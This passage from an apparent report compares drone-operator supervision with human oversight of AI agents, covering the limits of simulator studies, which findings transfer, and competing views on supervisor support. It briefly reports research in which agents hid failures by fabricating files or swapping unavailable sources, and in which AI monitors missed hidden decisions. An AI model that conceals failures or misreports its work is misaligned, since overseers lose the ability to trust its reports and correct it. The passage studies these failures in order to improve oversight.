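This difference is one of degree, because drone crews also have to understand what they see, as the misjudged cargo in Kabul showed. But it still means agent designers have more to learn from research on comprehension than from research on making a target visible. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people nearly always made extra checks but often didn't test a relevant risk.

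The comparison with drones can also make agents seem easier to supervise than they are, because an agent often writes the account that its supervisor checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or replacing unavailable sources with others. Passi and Singh consider an agent's explanation of its own actions a poor substitute for reliable records, because the explanation can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Research on camera feeds and instruments offers little help with detecting false accounts like these.

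Unlike a human supervisor, software can read an agent's entire trace without getting tired, but it can still miss problems. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) warns that an AI system with a set task can omit hazards it would otherwise report, and that people who trust the system are the least equipped to notice. The AI monitors in AgentMonBench missed many hidden decisions even though finding them was their task. When a monitor finds something, it usually sends a person an alert. The supervisor then depends on an imperfect alarm, a situation many of the drone experiments studied.

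The third step of the argument is therefore strongest for people who watch agents live, respond to alerts or supervise several agents at once, and weakest for someone who reads one agent's finished work at their own pace.

### Limits of the simulator studies

The experiments have important limits even as evidence about drones. Many of the participants had never operated a drone. In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues, 2019), psychology students supervised the four drones during the two-hour mission in which accuracy fell and then recovered. *Evaluation of fNIRS signal components elicited by cognitive and hypercapnic stimuli* used 13 people with no experience of drone simulators, who looked for a red civilian bus in 12-minute tasks. The 22 participants in *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional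 State Based on Physiological Data* were young men from the same degree course who were used to video games. The researchers had good reason to choose them, since the drone swarm was experimental and had no expert operators.

Some studies have involved professionals. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory randomly assigned 22 drone operators to a system with high or low reliability. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of studies with subject matter experts.

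These limits are hard to correct for because they can distort the results in opposite directions. A new display may help a student more than a professional who already knows where to look. But short sessions and frequent targets may make people seem more reliable than they would be on a quiet 12-hour shift.

Few researchers have tested whether laboratory results hold at work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, a database of medical research, but knew of only four earlier studies in real settings. An early study of radar operators found a decline, but a later one with 16 operators did not. In the third, airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. The fourth was the Norwegian study of mammograms.

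Researchers often make a task less realistic to measure performance better. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the subject, explains that they have designed tasks to produce many false alarms, or asked for a confidence rating after every response, to measure sensitivity more reliably. Neither is typical of real monitoring work. Most people who supervise agents work in offices, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far such findings apply there, because many laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding.

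Research on drone displays is also at an early stage. In *Current Challenges in Mission Planning Systems for UAVs*, Huttner and Friedrich reviewed 25 publications from 2017 to 2023. Eight were mainly proofs of concept and nine were experimental evaluations. They also describe a 2017 analysis of 27 papers on drone swarms, which found very few guidelines that applied across different uses. A lesson from one drone task may not apply even to another drone task, so designers should test it again before relying on it for agents.

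Realistic tests of supervision should be easier to run with agents than with drones, because an experiment can show participants the same trace, on the same screen, that a supervisor would see at work. A drone simulator has to imitate an aircraft. The main difference between an agent experiment and real work would be the supervisor's own stake in the result, which is hard to reproduce.

### Which findings carry over

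| Finding from drones and similar tasks | Does it apply to agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People miss faults that the display leaves out | Yes | Agents' summaries and logs cause the same problem |
| Confidence and preference are poor signs of detection | Yes | Experiments with agents found the same |
| Operators overlook machines that are waiting for help | Yes | Developers who run several agents report this too |
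| Detection falls during a long watch | Plausible but untested | Many reviewers of agents' work set their own pace |
| Frequent false alarms make people respond slowly | Plausible but untested | Someone who isn't busy may have time to check each alert |
| A change log helps people catch up after an absence | Plausible but untested | Software may not recognize the changes that matter |
| Figures for break times, alarm reliability and drones per person | No | They vary widely even among drones and similar tasks |
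| Remedies for delayed pictures and course drift | No | Agents have no direct equivalent |

Researchers have observed the findings marked "yes" directly in people who supervise agents, so these findings no longer depend on the comparison with drones. For the plausible findings, the drone studies mainly suggest what to test.

Findings about failures seem to apply to AI agents better than findings about remedies, so the fourth step is only half right. Almost any supervisor can overlook a change, but whether a display helps depends on the job. The CHEX table worked very well for people who only had to report changes, but a similar table didn't help students who also had to defend a ship.

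### Three views of what supervisors need

Some designers believe that better interfaces can make human review effective. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes giving supervisors a live, editable view of the application's verified state instead of having them passively read the agent's steps. For the shopping task, this view could show what is really in the cart. Anthropic holds that users can oversee an agent well without approving everything it does, as long as they can step in at important moments. It also calls for new ways for people and AI to manage risk together. It argues that people are still monitoring because experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of its runs, compared with 5% for new users.

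The interruption rate doesn't show how many faults those users missed. Better displays have produced large gains when people knew what to look for, but the redesigned trace that Microsoft's researchers tested didn't help people catch more wrong answers. That result is a reason to doubt that better interfaces alone will be enough, although one small experiment can't rule out that a better design would help.

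Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop isn't enough without support from the organizations around them. They say a supervisor must know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control, and be able to intervene in time. They find that companies tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the knowledge and visibility people need to use them well. They also want any organization that adopts agents to secure access to logs and independent review, give supervisors time and training, and decide who can halt an agent. Otherwise the supervisor becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent.

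*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes a similar case. It accepts that better tools are necessary but argues that no interface can fully solve approval fatigue in long sessions or give a supervisor skills they lack. It therefore recommends scheduled breaks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Its support isn't entirely independent, because Samir Passi is an author of both works.

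The official response to the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes fits this view, since investigators recommended changes to training and procedures more than to cameras. Passi and Singh rely largely on fieldwork and interviews, which show convincingly how a reviewer can miss a fault but not how many faults audit rights or extra training would prevent. They also ask builders for better displays, such as ones that let users click on part of a result to see how the agent produced it, so they disagree with interface designers mainly about whether such displays are enough.

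The Dagstuhl participants want oversight to be designed and tested as a whole job. They consider it effective only if it reduces the risks enough, which requires an overseer with access to the relevant facts, power to act, self-control and intentions that suit the role. Langer and colleagues propose comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight, and measuring how quickly people resolve problems and at what cost. Organizations should then keep revising the arrangement as new problems appear. The participants also suggest that auditors who review work afterwards may need different tools from people who watch it live.

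Gaube and colleagues turned these ideas into a template and tried it on four uses of AI, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, they found by filling it in that having two official overseers could leave neither really taking responsibility. The exercise identified a possible weakness, but it didn't measure whether the overseers caught more bad decisions.

Testing this third view could help settle the dispute between the other two. An employer could give some reviewers a better screen, others more time and the authority to stop the agent, and a third group all of these, then plant known faults in the work and count how many each group catches and how many false alarms it raises. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting errors to check whether supervisors are still catching them. Airports already do something similar by adding simulated threats to the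 images that baggage screeners see during ordinary shifts.
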